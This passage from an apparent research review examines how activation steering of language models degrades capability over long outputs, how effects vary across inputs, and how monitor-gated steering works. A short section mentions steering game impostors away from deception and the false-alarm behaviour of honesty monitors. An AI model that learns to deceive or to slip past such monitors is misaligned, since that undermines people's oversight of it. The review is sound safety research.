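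Both formulas assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and Sinha and colleagues present theirs only as an illustration. In real reasoning, errors cluster on particular problems. Suppose half of all problems cause no errors and the other half cause errors in 0.2% of steps. The average is still 0.1%, but the model now solves 57% of 1,000-step problems instead of 37%. Some wrong steps also do no harm because the model abandons that approach anyway, but one error can make the next more likely.

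Such a calculation can be far off, as Vitenko's count of repairs on hard MATH problems shows. If each repair that steering removed had left a fatal error, and these errors had fallen on solutions independently, steering would have spoiled about 46% of the otherwise correct solutions. Vitenko measured a loss of only three points. Part of the explanation may be that a "repair" here means that a wrong provisional answer became right, and a provisional answer can be wrong simply because the model hasn't finished. The formulas are useful for showing that slight damage at each step could matter, but a developer can't use them to predict the loss.

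### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured how mistakes in the text affect later steps, without any steering. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without thinking, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

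Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carried forward. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Errors in the history also lowered accuracy in larger models, but not in models that thought before answering.

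If steering raises the error rate of a model that answers directly, the extra errors may cause more errors. This feedback affects the score only on tasks where the model can recover from a mistake, because when one wrong step spoils the answer, later errors can't lower the score further.

The result for thinking models is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether damage accumulates during long reasoning. The planted errors were in earlier replies, and an error in a chain of thought that the model is still writing may do more harm because the next steps use its result. A steering vector that makes a model less likely to reconsider its earlier steps might also weaken whatever protects these models.

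### Catching mistakes while steering continues

A model can sometimes recover while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things while boosting an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing how people stand, sit and lie down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and it started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

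Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The judge counted only restarts that were explicit in the text, so these figures leave out any silent corrections.

A low recovery rate may not be due to steering, because the model might rarely react to off-topic text even without it. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Together, these rates imply that restarts improved roughly 7–13% of the unsteered model's answers and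 1–1.5% of the steered model's.

This is fairly direct evidence that steering can weaken error repair, because both models were continuing the same kind of off-topic text. But the steering was extreme. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength of each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100, while unsteered answers averaged around 90. The errors also involved drifting off topic, not making wrong steps in a calculation, and Llama-3.3-70B has no reasoning training. The experiment doesn't show how much a milder vector would weaken error repair in a reasoning model.

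Good text already in the context also gives some protection against the effects of steering. Answers scored 8.7 for relevance under steering alone. When the steered model continued an on-topic opening written without steering, the continuation scored 30.4. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5, but McKenzie and colleagues selected these cases because the correction worked, which probably explains part of the difference.

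### How much the cache can carry

When a vector is added at a single layer, the stored edits can build up only to a limited extent. If every token is steered at layer 20 and the text is kept fixed, a new token's activations up to that layer depend on earlier tokens only through their lower layers, which the edits have not changed. The vector is therefore added to the same activation as if no earlier token had been steered. Earlier edits can affect the new token only in the layers above, through attention.

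Attention is a weighted average, which limits the effect there as well. Let $w_i$ be the share of attention that earlier token $i$ receives, and $W_V$ the matrix that turns an activation into a value. If the weights stay the same, steering a set $S$ of earlier tokens shifts the output of an attention head by

$$\Delta o = \alpha\, W_V v \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so the shift can never exceed $\alpha W_V v$, however long the output. Zhu and Zhu use the same kind of sum to calculate how strong one edit must be to imitate weaker edits at many positions. Of the strengths they tried on OLMo 3 7B, the one they predicted matched the weaker edits most closely.

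In practice, edits also change the keys, and therefore the weights, and each higher layer works on activations that the layers below have already altered. The total effect could be larger than this formula suggests. But the model has a fixed number of layers, and only a written token can take the effect back to the bottom of the stack. Damage through the text has no such limit, and can keep growing for as long as the model writes. (Interventions at several layers, such as the activation cap of Lu and colleagues, can also act on activations that their own edits lower down have changed.)

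Vitenko measured the effect of the cache directly, using 789 answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written with the vector added at every paragraph break. The model often fails the questions used, and its answers averaged about 2,400 tokens. Vitenko ran each answer through the model twice, once with the vector added in the original places and once without it, and compared the probabilities of every token in the two runs.

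About 1% of the tokens came right after an edit, and their probability changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other 1.9 million tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median probability ratio was 1.00, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than 20%, and only 30 ratios exceeded 10.

These figures cover whole answers, so they could mask a larger effect near the end. But even if all the larger changes fell in the last tenth of the tokens, about 91% of the tokens there would still have changed by less than 20%. The larger changes affected 0.9% of all tokens, or about 22 per answer, and a few of those might be at points where the solution could turn out right or wrong. Still, the cache seems unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy that this vector caused on hard problems.

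The result may depend heavily on how few tokens Vitenko edited. About 24 of the 2,400 tokens were edited, and these would receive 1% of the model's attention if it were spread evenly. If the model were steered at every token, the steered tokens would receive nearly all of its attention, so we can learn little about that case from this test.

### Why the replay cannot detect errors in the text

Both runs in this test read the same text, including any mistakes that steering caused. Suppose steering makes the model skip a check and write $x = 7$ when the right value is 8. With or without steering, the model then reads $x = 7$ and gives a high probability to later lines that use 7. The ratio for those lines is close to 1 even though the answer is wrong. The test also can't measure the value of the skipped check, because a check the model never wrote has no tokens to compare.

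Detecting this kind of damage requires letting the model write new text. A developer could cut steered and unsteered solutions partway through and finish each one both with and without steering. Before turning steering off, the developer would need to recompute the cache to remove the steering edits. If steered openings still led to more wrong answers when finished without steering, the damage would be in the text. If accuracy recovered, continued steering must have caused the harm, perhaps by preventing the model from repairing its mistakes.

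Vitenko let the model write new text in an earlier experiment on 120 mostly easy questions, but measured doubt and repetition instead of accuracy. Without steering, 16% of the first five paragraphs opened with doubt, compared with 47% of the 31st to 50th. With steering, the share was at most 0.5% at every position, so the vector's effect did not wear off. But because steering removed nearly all the doubt from the start, this measure could not have shown the effect getting stronger. The answers did not become more repetitive towards the end, and the paragraphs stayed about the same length.

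### Twenty-turn conversations

Damage built up in long conversations when steering acted on every token. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, toward five concepts such as islands and textures. They ran 30 conversations per method, each with 20 replies of up to 300 tokens, and kept the edited cache throughout. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

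The paper compares standard methods with its own, which tries to remove confounds such as topic and writing style from the steering vector. Its method starts with the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the part of that difference along directions where activations vary more for the target than for the other concepts. Linear-AcT, an existing method, rescales and shifts each component of the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

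| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound-filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With contrastive activation addition, the model expressed the concept about as often at the end as at the start, but its replies became repetitive. The model also lost fluency with the filtered vector, but not when unsteered. Filtering seems to have slowed the damage without stopping it. The 13-point drop in the filtered vector's combined score is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations. If replies in the same conversation tend to pass or fail together, the 95% interval could be as wide as ±17 points. The 52-point loss of fluency with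 contrastive activation addition is far too large to be chance.

The comparison does not match the methods on effect or fluency. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first turn, and with contrastive activation addition, a third of the replies already failed on fluency in the first three turns. A weaker vector might have kept replies fluent for longer, though they would probably have expressed the concept less often.

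Fluency can decline steadily even if each turn does no more damage than the one before. If conversations that get stuck in a loop never get out, a constant risk of getting stuck is enough to cause the decline. Fluency would fall from 65% to 13% if 9% of the conversations that were still fluent broke down at each turn, and from 98% to 83% if 1% did.

These results do not separate the cache's effect from the text's, but the text is a more likely cause because attention to the edited tokens is limited. If attention were spread evenly, 300 edited tokens after a 50-token question would already receive 86% of it by the end of the first reply, leaving little room for the cache's effect to grow over the next 19 turns. The text can sustain a loop because a phrase that already appears several times in the context is more likely to appear again. Running the finished conversations through the model with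 and without the edits, as Vitenko did, would show how much the cache contributed.

Herbster and colleagues found a similar pattern in shorter conversations, with one copy of Llama-3.3-70B playing the user and a steered copy replying. A fixed vector caused more repetition than either of their two gated methods, which edit only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In 10-turn conversations with a distressed user, coherence declined with the fixed vector but not with the gated methods. In 5-turn conversations about honesty, replies stayed coherent with all three methods. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation goes on, so repetition counts as damage only where it exceeds that baseline.

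Neither group measured whether the replies were correct, so even the conversations that stayed fluent don't show that the model could still reason well.

### Steering once and then stopping

A developer can keep edits from building up by steering only at the start. Belitsky and colleagues do this by editing the attention cache once, after the model has read the prompt. At every layer, they add one vector to the stored keys of the prompt's last token and another to its stored values. The model then writes without further edits. They argue that this edit does not compound as ordinary steering does, because stored keys and values do not pass through the layers again.

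Their experiments do not test this argument over long outputs. They used the method to make small models reason step by step, and the steered answers averaged only 225 to 329 tokens. At that length, neither method visibly lowered scores on GSM8K, where the six models averaged 49.1% without steering, 49.1% with the one-time edit and 49.6% with ordinary steering. The one-time edit did better than ordinary steering in 19 of 24 comparisons across four benchmarks. But both methods were meant to improve reasoning, so these scores mix the intended benefit with any damage.

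Zhu and Zhu argue for steering only a few tokens. In one of their tests, they steered OLMo 3 7B with a vector that makes it refuse harmful requests. Steering for longer made the model a little safer but lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro more. In one example, they steered only at the last token of the prompt, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. SPARE's losses on GSM8K showed that a single edit can also do lasting damage.

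The comparison may somewhat overstate the accuracy lost by steering at every token. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the last, and chose the safest one that kept at least 80% of the original capability score. A strength between two of those values might have reduced accuracy less while giving the same safety benefit.

### Which schedules the evidence covers

The evidence on long outputs differs a great deal between steering schedules:

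| When the vector acts | Length of output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, in conversation | Up to 6,000 tokens over 20 replies | Fluency fell, by very different amounts for different vectors (Xenos and colleagues) |
| Every token, in reasoning | About 10,000 tokens | Accuracy unchanged, with a vector that had little effect (Luo and Chen) |
| Paragraph breaks | About 2,400 tokens in the cache test; up to 32,768 in the accuracy tests | Little effect through the cache, but lower accuracy on hard problems (Vitenko) |
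| Once, after the prompt | 225–329 tokens on average | Accuracy mostly unchanged or higher (Belitsky and colleagues) |

The biggest gap in the evidence is for steering at every token, a common way to use these vectors. None of these experiments measured accuracy over thousands of tokens of reasoning with an every-token vector strong enough to clearly change the model's behaviour. The collapse in conversation suggests that accuracy could fall, but Luo and Chen's result shows that thousands of edits need not lower it. The missing evidence for one-time steering is easier to collect, because a developer only has to run the same edit on longer problems.

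## How much the effect varies from one input to the next

The capability losses in the experiments so far are averages over many questions, and very different patterns can produce the same average. A loss of one point could mean that steering made one correct answer in a hundred wrong and didn't affect the rest, or that it made six wrong and corrected five. Research on the intended effect of steering gives a reason to suspect the second pattern, because the same vector often pushes different inputs in opposite directions.

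### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect of steering on each input separately. They used contrastive activation addition to build one vector for each of 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or goals. They tested each vector on other questions from the same set, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

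For question $i$, let $m_i$ be the score (logit) the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the score it gives to the other answer. Tan and colleagues measured this difference at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m_i(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}$$

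If the slope is negative, the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that question, and Tan and colleagues call the question anti-steerable. The slope for a whole dataset is the average of the individual slopes, so it can be positive even when many questions have negative slopes. For example, if 60% of the questions had a slope of 2 and the other 40% had a slope of −1, the average would be 0.8.

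Something like this happened in practice. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

The approximation used earlier for MMLU answer letters shows how this can happen. The vector is the same for every question, but its effect also depends on the gradients of the answer scores, which vary with the text the model has just read. The effect can therefore differ in sign from one question to the next.

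The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B (or Yes or No) stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not just encode a letter. But the vectors often still moved the model more easily toward one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. For example, if the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the slope and a bias toward A adds or subtracts 1, the slope is 1.5 on questions where A shows the behaviour and −0.5 on questions where B shows it. The average slope is positive, but the vector moves the model away from the behaviour on half of the questions.

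Neither randomising the letters nor recalibrating the answer probabilities can fix a bias in how the later layers respond to the vector. Recalibration corrects a model's preference for a letter, but not how easily the vector pushes the model towards that letter. In many datasets, though, letters and Yes/No answers explained less than half of the variation.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 similar datasets, they tried seven prompt formats that added instructions, solved examples or the answer itself in different combinations. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500. Every format moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly best, but 29–43% of samples shifted in the wrong direction, depending on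 the format. Across individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

If the shifts followed a bell curve, a third going the wrong way would mean their standard deviation was about 2.3 times the average shift. But a shift the wrong way doesn't necessarily change the answer. Braun and colleagues count a sample as shifting the wrong way if the score difference falls at all, and a fall from 4.0 to 3.9, for example, lowers the probability of the answer only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

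### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer follow-up posted in 2026, Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict reliability. Each training question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. If the differences point in very different directions, their average poorly approximates the change that any particular question needs.

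The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the group means along that direction, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations. Datasets that scored higher on either predictor had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. Even in the six most steerable datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of samples, depending on the prompt format.

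Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had a judge model score the written answers. The distance between the positive and negative activations correlated at −0.045 with how strongly the behaviour appeared. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong link. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak used the raw distance, whereas $d'$ divides it by the spread, and because they scored free text instead of answer letters.

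Even a good predictor of this kind identifies unreliable behaviours but not the individual inputs on which steering will fail. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of whether the similarity of difference vectors correlates with the steering outcome for single samples. The correlation was −0.034, and 0.019 in a check on Qwen2.5-14B. A developer apparently has to run the inputs to find out which ones move the wrong way.

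### From the intended effect to right and wrong answers

None of these studies measured how capability cost varies between inputs. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues measured the scores of a single answer token, mostly on attitude questions with no correct answer. The 29–43% figure therefore can't be read as, or converted into, the share of tasks that steering damages.

Variation in a vector's effect across inputs is still a reason to check whether steering changes answers on long reasoning tasks. A model that reasons at length chooses thousands of tokens, and some of those choices determine whether the solution succeeds. If a vector widens the score gap between the right step and the wrong one on some problems and narrows it on others, steering will fix some solutions and break others. The number of solutions affected depends on how close the scores are. A shift of 0.5 can reverse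 a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 4, so even large variation in the scores could change few answers.

In one case, steering improved one kind of answer at the expense of another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined steering that seemed to fix models' failure to recognise contradictions. Much of the apparent improvement came from raising the scores of particular answer tokens, which adding a constant to those scores would do equally well. Accuracy on entailment questions, where one statement follows from another, fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, a drop that a test with only contradiction questions would have missed.

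### Gains and losses in a reasoning task

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that steering improved and worsened on ChainSearch, a written reasoning task based on the Countdown numbers game. The model receives six numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, writing out every step and marking each attempt it abandons. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then find 10 × 50 − 75. They trained a model with 3 million parameters, small enough for them to test hundreds of steering settings. It solved 71% of the test problems.

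The steering was meant to improve answers. One kind of vector came from a linear probe that predicts whether the solution will be correct, and another was the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect solutions. A third was trained directly to make correct final answers more probable. By the end of a solution, the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about 94% of the time, but steering with the vectors did not reliably improve answers. The table shows three settings for steering attention heads, each tested on 256 problems with and without steering.

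| Vector | Problems improved | Problems worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Trained directly | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

The net changes are gains of 0.4 and 0.8 points and a loss of 1.6 points. The 95% intervals extend more than two points on either side, so none of these changes differs clearly from zero. Reversing a vector's sign did not consistently turn losses into gains, which it should have done if the vector controlled correctness. When Nwadike and colleagues steered at more positions in each solution, more outcomes changed, mainly for the worse.

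Similar numbers of gains and losses can also come from different rates. At 71% accuracy, about 182 of the 256 problems start out right and 74 start out wrong. The difference-of-means vector made about 2% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 7% of the wrong ones. At the same rates, a model with 95% accuracy would lose about 1.8 points, because it has many more right answers to lose. These rates are very rough because so few answers flipped, but "no net change" on a weak model may not carry over to a strong one.

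ChainSearch is evidence that steering can either improve or worsen reasoning outcomes. Its model is tiny and its vectors target correctness itself, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in a large model or with a vector for honesty or refusal.

The effect can also disappear when the same method of making a steering vector is used on a different model. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in one ordinary chat model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but has learned to reason at length. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as problems that invite people to ignore base rates, and measured how often the model gave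 that answer. Steering moved this rate between 31% and 69% in the ordinary model. In the reasoning model, the same protocol produced only small fluctuations with no consistent trend (a range of 5 points at one layer), although a probe could still detect the bias distinction.

This result concerns the intended effect, and Liu and Sreedhar limit it to a fixed vector at an uncalibrated strength. It matters for capability tests because finding no capability loss in the reasoning model at that strength would show very little, as with any steering too weak to change the behaviour.

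### The same loss from 110 flips or from 12

Suppose a developer tests two interventions on the same 1,000 questions, of which the unmodified model answers 800 correctly. Each lowers accuracy by one point:

| | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 60 | 50 | −1.0 point (−3.1 to +1.1) | 7.5% |
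| Intervention B | 11 | 1 | −1.0 point (−1.7 to −0.3) | 1.4% |

The width of the interval again depends on the total number of flips. A has 110 flips and B has 12, so A's interval is about three times as wide as B's.

An exact McNemar test leads to the same conclusion. It uses only the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 0.39 for A and about 0.006 for B. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses the same test to compare kinds of pushback that make a model abandon a correct answer.

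The loss from B is statistically significant and the loss from A is not, even though A spoiled more than five times as many correct answers. B does slight but definite harm, and someone who switched to it would rarely notice a difference. With an allowed loss of two points, B passes but A fails, because A's true average effect could be anything from a three-point loss to a small gain.

Whether the flips matter depends on the user. Someone who runs a large batch of unrelated questions and cares only about the total score can offset A's losses against its gains. But a company that has checked the model on its own recurring tasks would find that about one in 13 of the tasks that used to work now fails. Fifty new successes on other questions would be little help, especially if nobody knows which questions they are. If the losses share a topic or format, the developer also learns of a pattern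 that the average would have hidden.

There is a third possibility for A, which is that the steering did nothing at all.

### Questions, attempts and vectors

Because reasoning models usually sample their tokens, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it solves a question with probability $p$, two independent attempts give one success and one failure with probability

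$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5. A test with 220 such questions, plus 780 that the model always or never solves, would produce about 110 flips between two runs of the unmodified model. Before blaming A for its 60 losses, the developer should run the unmodified model twice and count the flips. Only an excess over that number is evidence that steering changed individual answers.

Changing the token limit alone can flip answers in long reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes AIME problems that a reasoning model solved with a smaller token budget and got wrong with a larger one. In a manual review of 80 such cases, the model had explicitly abandoned a correct answer in 54. On one problem, it found the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens but changed it to 198 when it had 8,000. A vector that lengthens or shortens the reasoning could flip answers in the same way without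 damaging any particular skill.

Repeating each question several times separates randomness between attempts from real differences between questions. One success followed by one failure is weak evidence of a real change, but a fall from eight successes in eight attempts to two in eight is very unlikely to be chance. Tan et al. and Braun et al. avoided this randomness by reading the answer scores directly, so the variation they found is between questions.

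For one fixed vector, tested with $k$ attempts at each of $n$ questions, the variance of the measured capability cost is about

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance of the true loss from one question to the next and $\sigma_S^2$ is the noise from sampling single answers. More attempts shrink only the second term, which limits what they can add to a small test. (The sample sizes this implies come later.)

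When users take a majority vote over several attempts, the effect of steering on the final answer depends on how reliable the model was on that question. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which has models correct their own sampled answers, points out that harmful flips in single answers need not change the final vote. Suppose a question has only one plausible wrong answer and the user takes a vote over 15 attempts. If steering lowers the success rate of single attempts from 80% to 70%, the vote's success rate falls from 99.6% to 95.0%. If steering lowers it from 55% to 45%, the vote's success rate falls from 65% to 35%.

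The third source of variation is the vector, since a different set of training examples gives a different vector, which may do more or less harm. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. In Braun's follow-up, vectors built from 150 examples had a similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500 in most datasets. At a similarity of 0.95, one vector still has a component at right angles to the other that is about 31% of its full length. Vitenko's random vectors did no measurable harm on MATH-500, so this component may be harmless, but nobody in these studies tested its effect on accuracy.

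Too few examples may also limit how strongly a developer can steer. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

Changing the prompt format altered the vectors much more than changing the sample did. Across Braun's seven formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Their average effects across datasets still had correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats, but the correlations on individual samples were much weaker, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects but work on different inputs. If capability losses behave the same way, two honesty vectors that each lower the score by one point could cause errors on different questions, and a developer who replaced one with the other would have to retest the recurring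 tasks.

An interval computed for a single vector doesn't include the variation that comes from rebuilding the vector, and neither do SteerScope's intervals. Bhandari and Wade rebuilt their vectors in each of five runs, but they also drew new test questions each time, so the spread between their runs combines differences between vectors with differences between questions. Rebuilding the vector while keeping the questions fixed would separate the two.

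## Monitors that gate an intervention or shape training

Gating an intervention limits capability loss because the intervention can't break answers it never edits. If a model needs correcting only when it starts to deceive someone, an operator can leave its mathematics alone, and its performance there should be almost unaffected. False alarms reduce this benefit, especially in long answers. Developers can instead use a monitor during training, which avoids false alarms at deployment but makes the capability loss harder to measure.

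### False alarms in long answers

A mathematics test normally contains nothing for an honesty monitor to catch, so any firing there is a false alarm. Suppose the monitor fires wrongly on a share $f$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. An answer of $T$ tokens then receives $fT$ unnecessary edits on average, and the chance that it receives at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

The table shows the results for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

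| Output | Tokens | Average false alarms | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer letter, scored from its probability | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Short written answer | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 | 5,602 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B on the 2025 AIME | 15,606 | 15.6 | over 99.99% |

This gate would leave 999 of 1,000 questions unedited in a test with single-letter answers, but it would edit almost every MATH-500 answer at least once.

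An edit doesn't necessarily damage the answer, and some edits may do more damage than others. If an always-on vector lowers accuracy by three points and every edit does equal damage, a gate that makes a thousandth of the edits would lower accuracy by 0.003 points. But SPARE edited one token per question and still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 10 points. A gate may also make larger edits than an always-on vector does.

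False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring tokens concern the same subject. If all the false alarms on MATH-500 fell on 5% of the answers, those answers would receive about 112 edits each and the rest none. The average loss might then be small even if the model failed badly on one topic. Counting affected answers avoids assuming that tokens are independent. If the monitor never fires in 300 harmless answers of realistic length, the developer can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of such answers.

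### Gates that edit one side of a boundary

Herbster and colleagues built two gates from the same classifier. For honesty, they had Llama-3.3-70B write honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and the affected user asked about it. They averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression, which gave a unit vector $\hat v$ pointing toward honesty and a boundary $m$ between the two groups. Both gates project each token's activation $h$ onto $\hat v$ and edit the activation only if the projection $\rho = \langle h, \hat v\rangle$ is less than $m$.

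Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every flagged token to the same target $s$. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary, with a strength $\alpha$ that can carry it further:

$$\text{StTP:}\quad h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{StMP:}\quad h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

The target for StTP is $s = \mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+$, where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' projections.

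The two methods treat a token just below the boundary very differently. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the honest answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP, which would put the StTP target at 10. A token at −0.1 would then move by 10.1 with StTP and by 0.8 with StMP. (A target 36 standard deviations out is less extreme than it sounds, because averages over whole answers vary less than single tokens do.)

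The table shows results on Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty and compassion scores were measured with a system prompt instructing the model to be dishonest or dismissive. The losses are on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

| Method | Honesty score | MMLU loss | Compassion score | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed vector at every token | 75 | about 13 | 78 | about 7 |
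| StTP | 77 | 16.4 | 75 | 3.9 |
| StMP | 62 | 3.3 | 71 | 0.1 |

With honesty steering, StTP achieved about the same effect as the fixed vector but lost slightly more accuracy. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to where activations from neutral text, such as MMLU questions, fall on this model, which is below or near the honesty boundary. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, and MMLU questions don't fit either category. The gate therefore edited harmless tokens, and StTP moved each one all the way to its target. Recording the share of MMLU tokens below the boundary would test this explanation.

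StMP lost much less accuracy than StTP, but it also had a smaller effect on honesty, 38 points compared with 53. The two methods were therefore not compared at equal effect, and a weaker setting of StTP might also have preserved more accuracy.

MMLU was again the most sensitive of the three capability tests, but these gates could edit every token of the question. MMLU might not be as sensitive to gates that edit only generated tokens.

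The large loss with StTP did not recur on Qwen3.6-27B, where honesty steering changed MMLU by at most about 0.6 points. Herbster and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But StTP also raised honesty less on that model, from 31 to 66, which may account for some of the difference.

The best evidence for gating comes from a third behaviour, toxicity. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed vector raised the score for non-toxic answers from 19.6 to 85.0, while StTP raised it to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones, so a 50% win rate means no loss. StTP won 44–51% across its range of strengths and StMP won 49–53%, but the fixed vector won only 6% at the strength that gave the score of 85.0. The gap in win rates is very large, although the match with the toxicity scores is imperfect because Herbster and colleagues steered layer 26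 for toxicity and layer 29 for AlpacaEval.

An unnoticed capability loss can also distort a safety result. Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors toward honesty in *Among Us*, a game that impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability. Their MMLU result for StTP on this model contradicts that claim, so some of the extra wins with StTP may have come from impostors playing worse.

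### A good detector that made a poor gate

Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to correct a wrong answer, and used it to decide when to turn steering off. This was needed because the steering vector for shortening reasoning removes useful checks along with useless ones. When the probe fired, the gate turned off steering at that break and the next three.

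The probe had an AUC of 0.84. This means that if we pick one break before a useful check and one other break at random, the probe gives the first a higher score 84% of the time. But useful checks followed only 769 of 150,501 breaks, about 0.5%. Vitenko set the gate to fire at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, where it caught 36.6% of the useful checks. The share of firings that were correct was therefore roughly

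$$\frac{0.366 \times 0.0051}{0.10} \approx 1.9\%$$

This is nearly four times better than chance, but about 98% of the firings were false alarms. AUC does not reflect that high share of false alarms because it doesn't depend on how rare the useful checks are.

Vitenko tested the gate on 400 hard MATH problems, with four attempts at each. The control skipped steering in randomly placed blocks of four breaks, leaving almost the same share of breaks unsteered as the gate did.

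| | Probe gate | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks left unsteered | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per solution | 0.48 | 0.24 |
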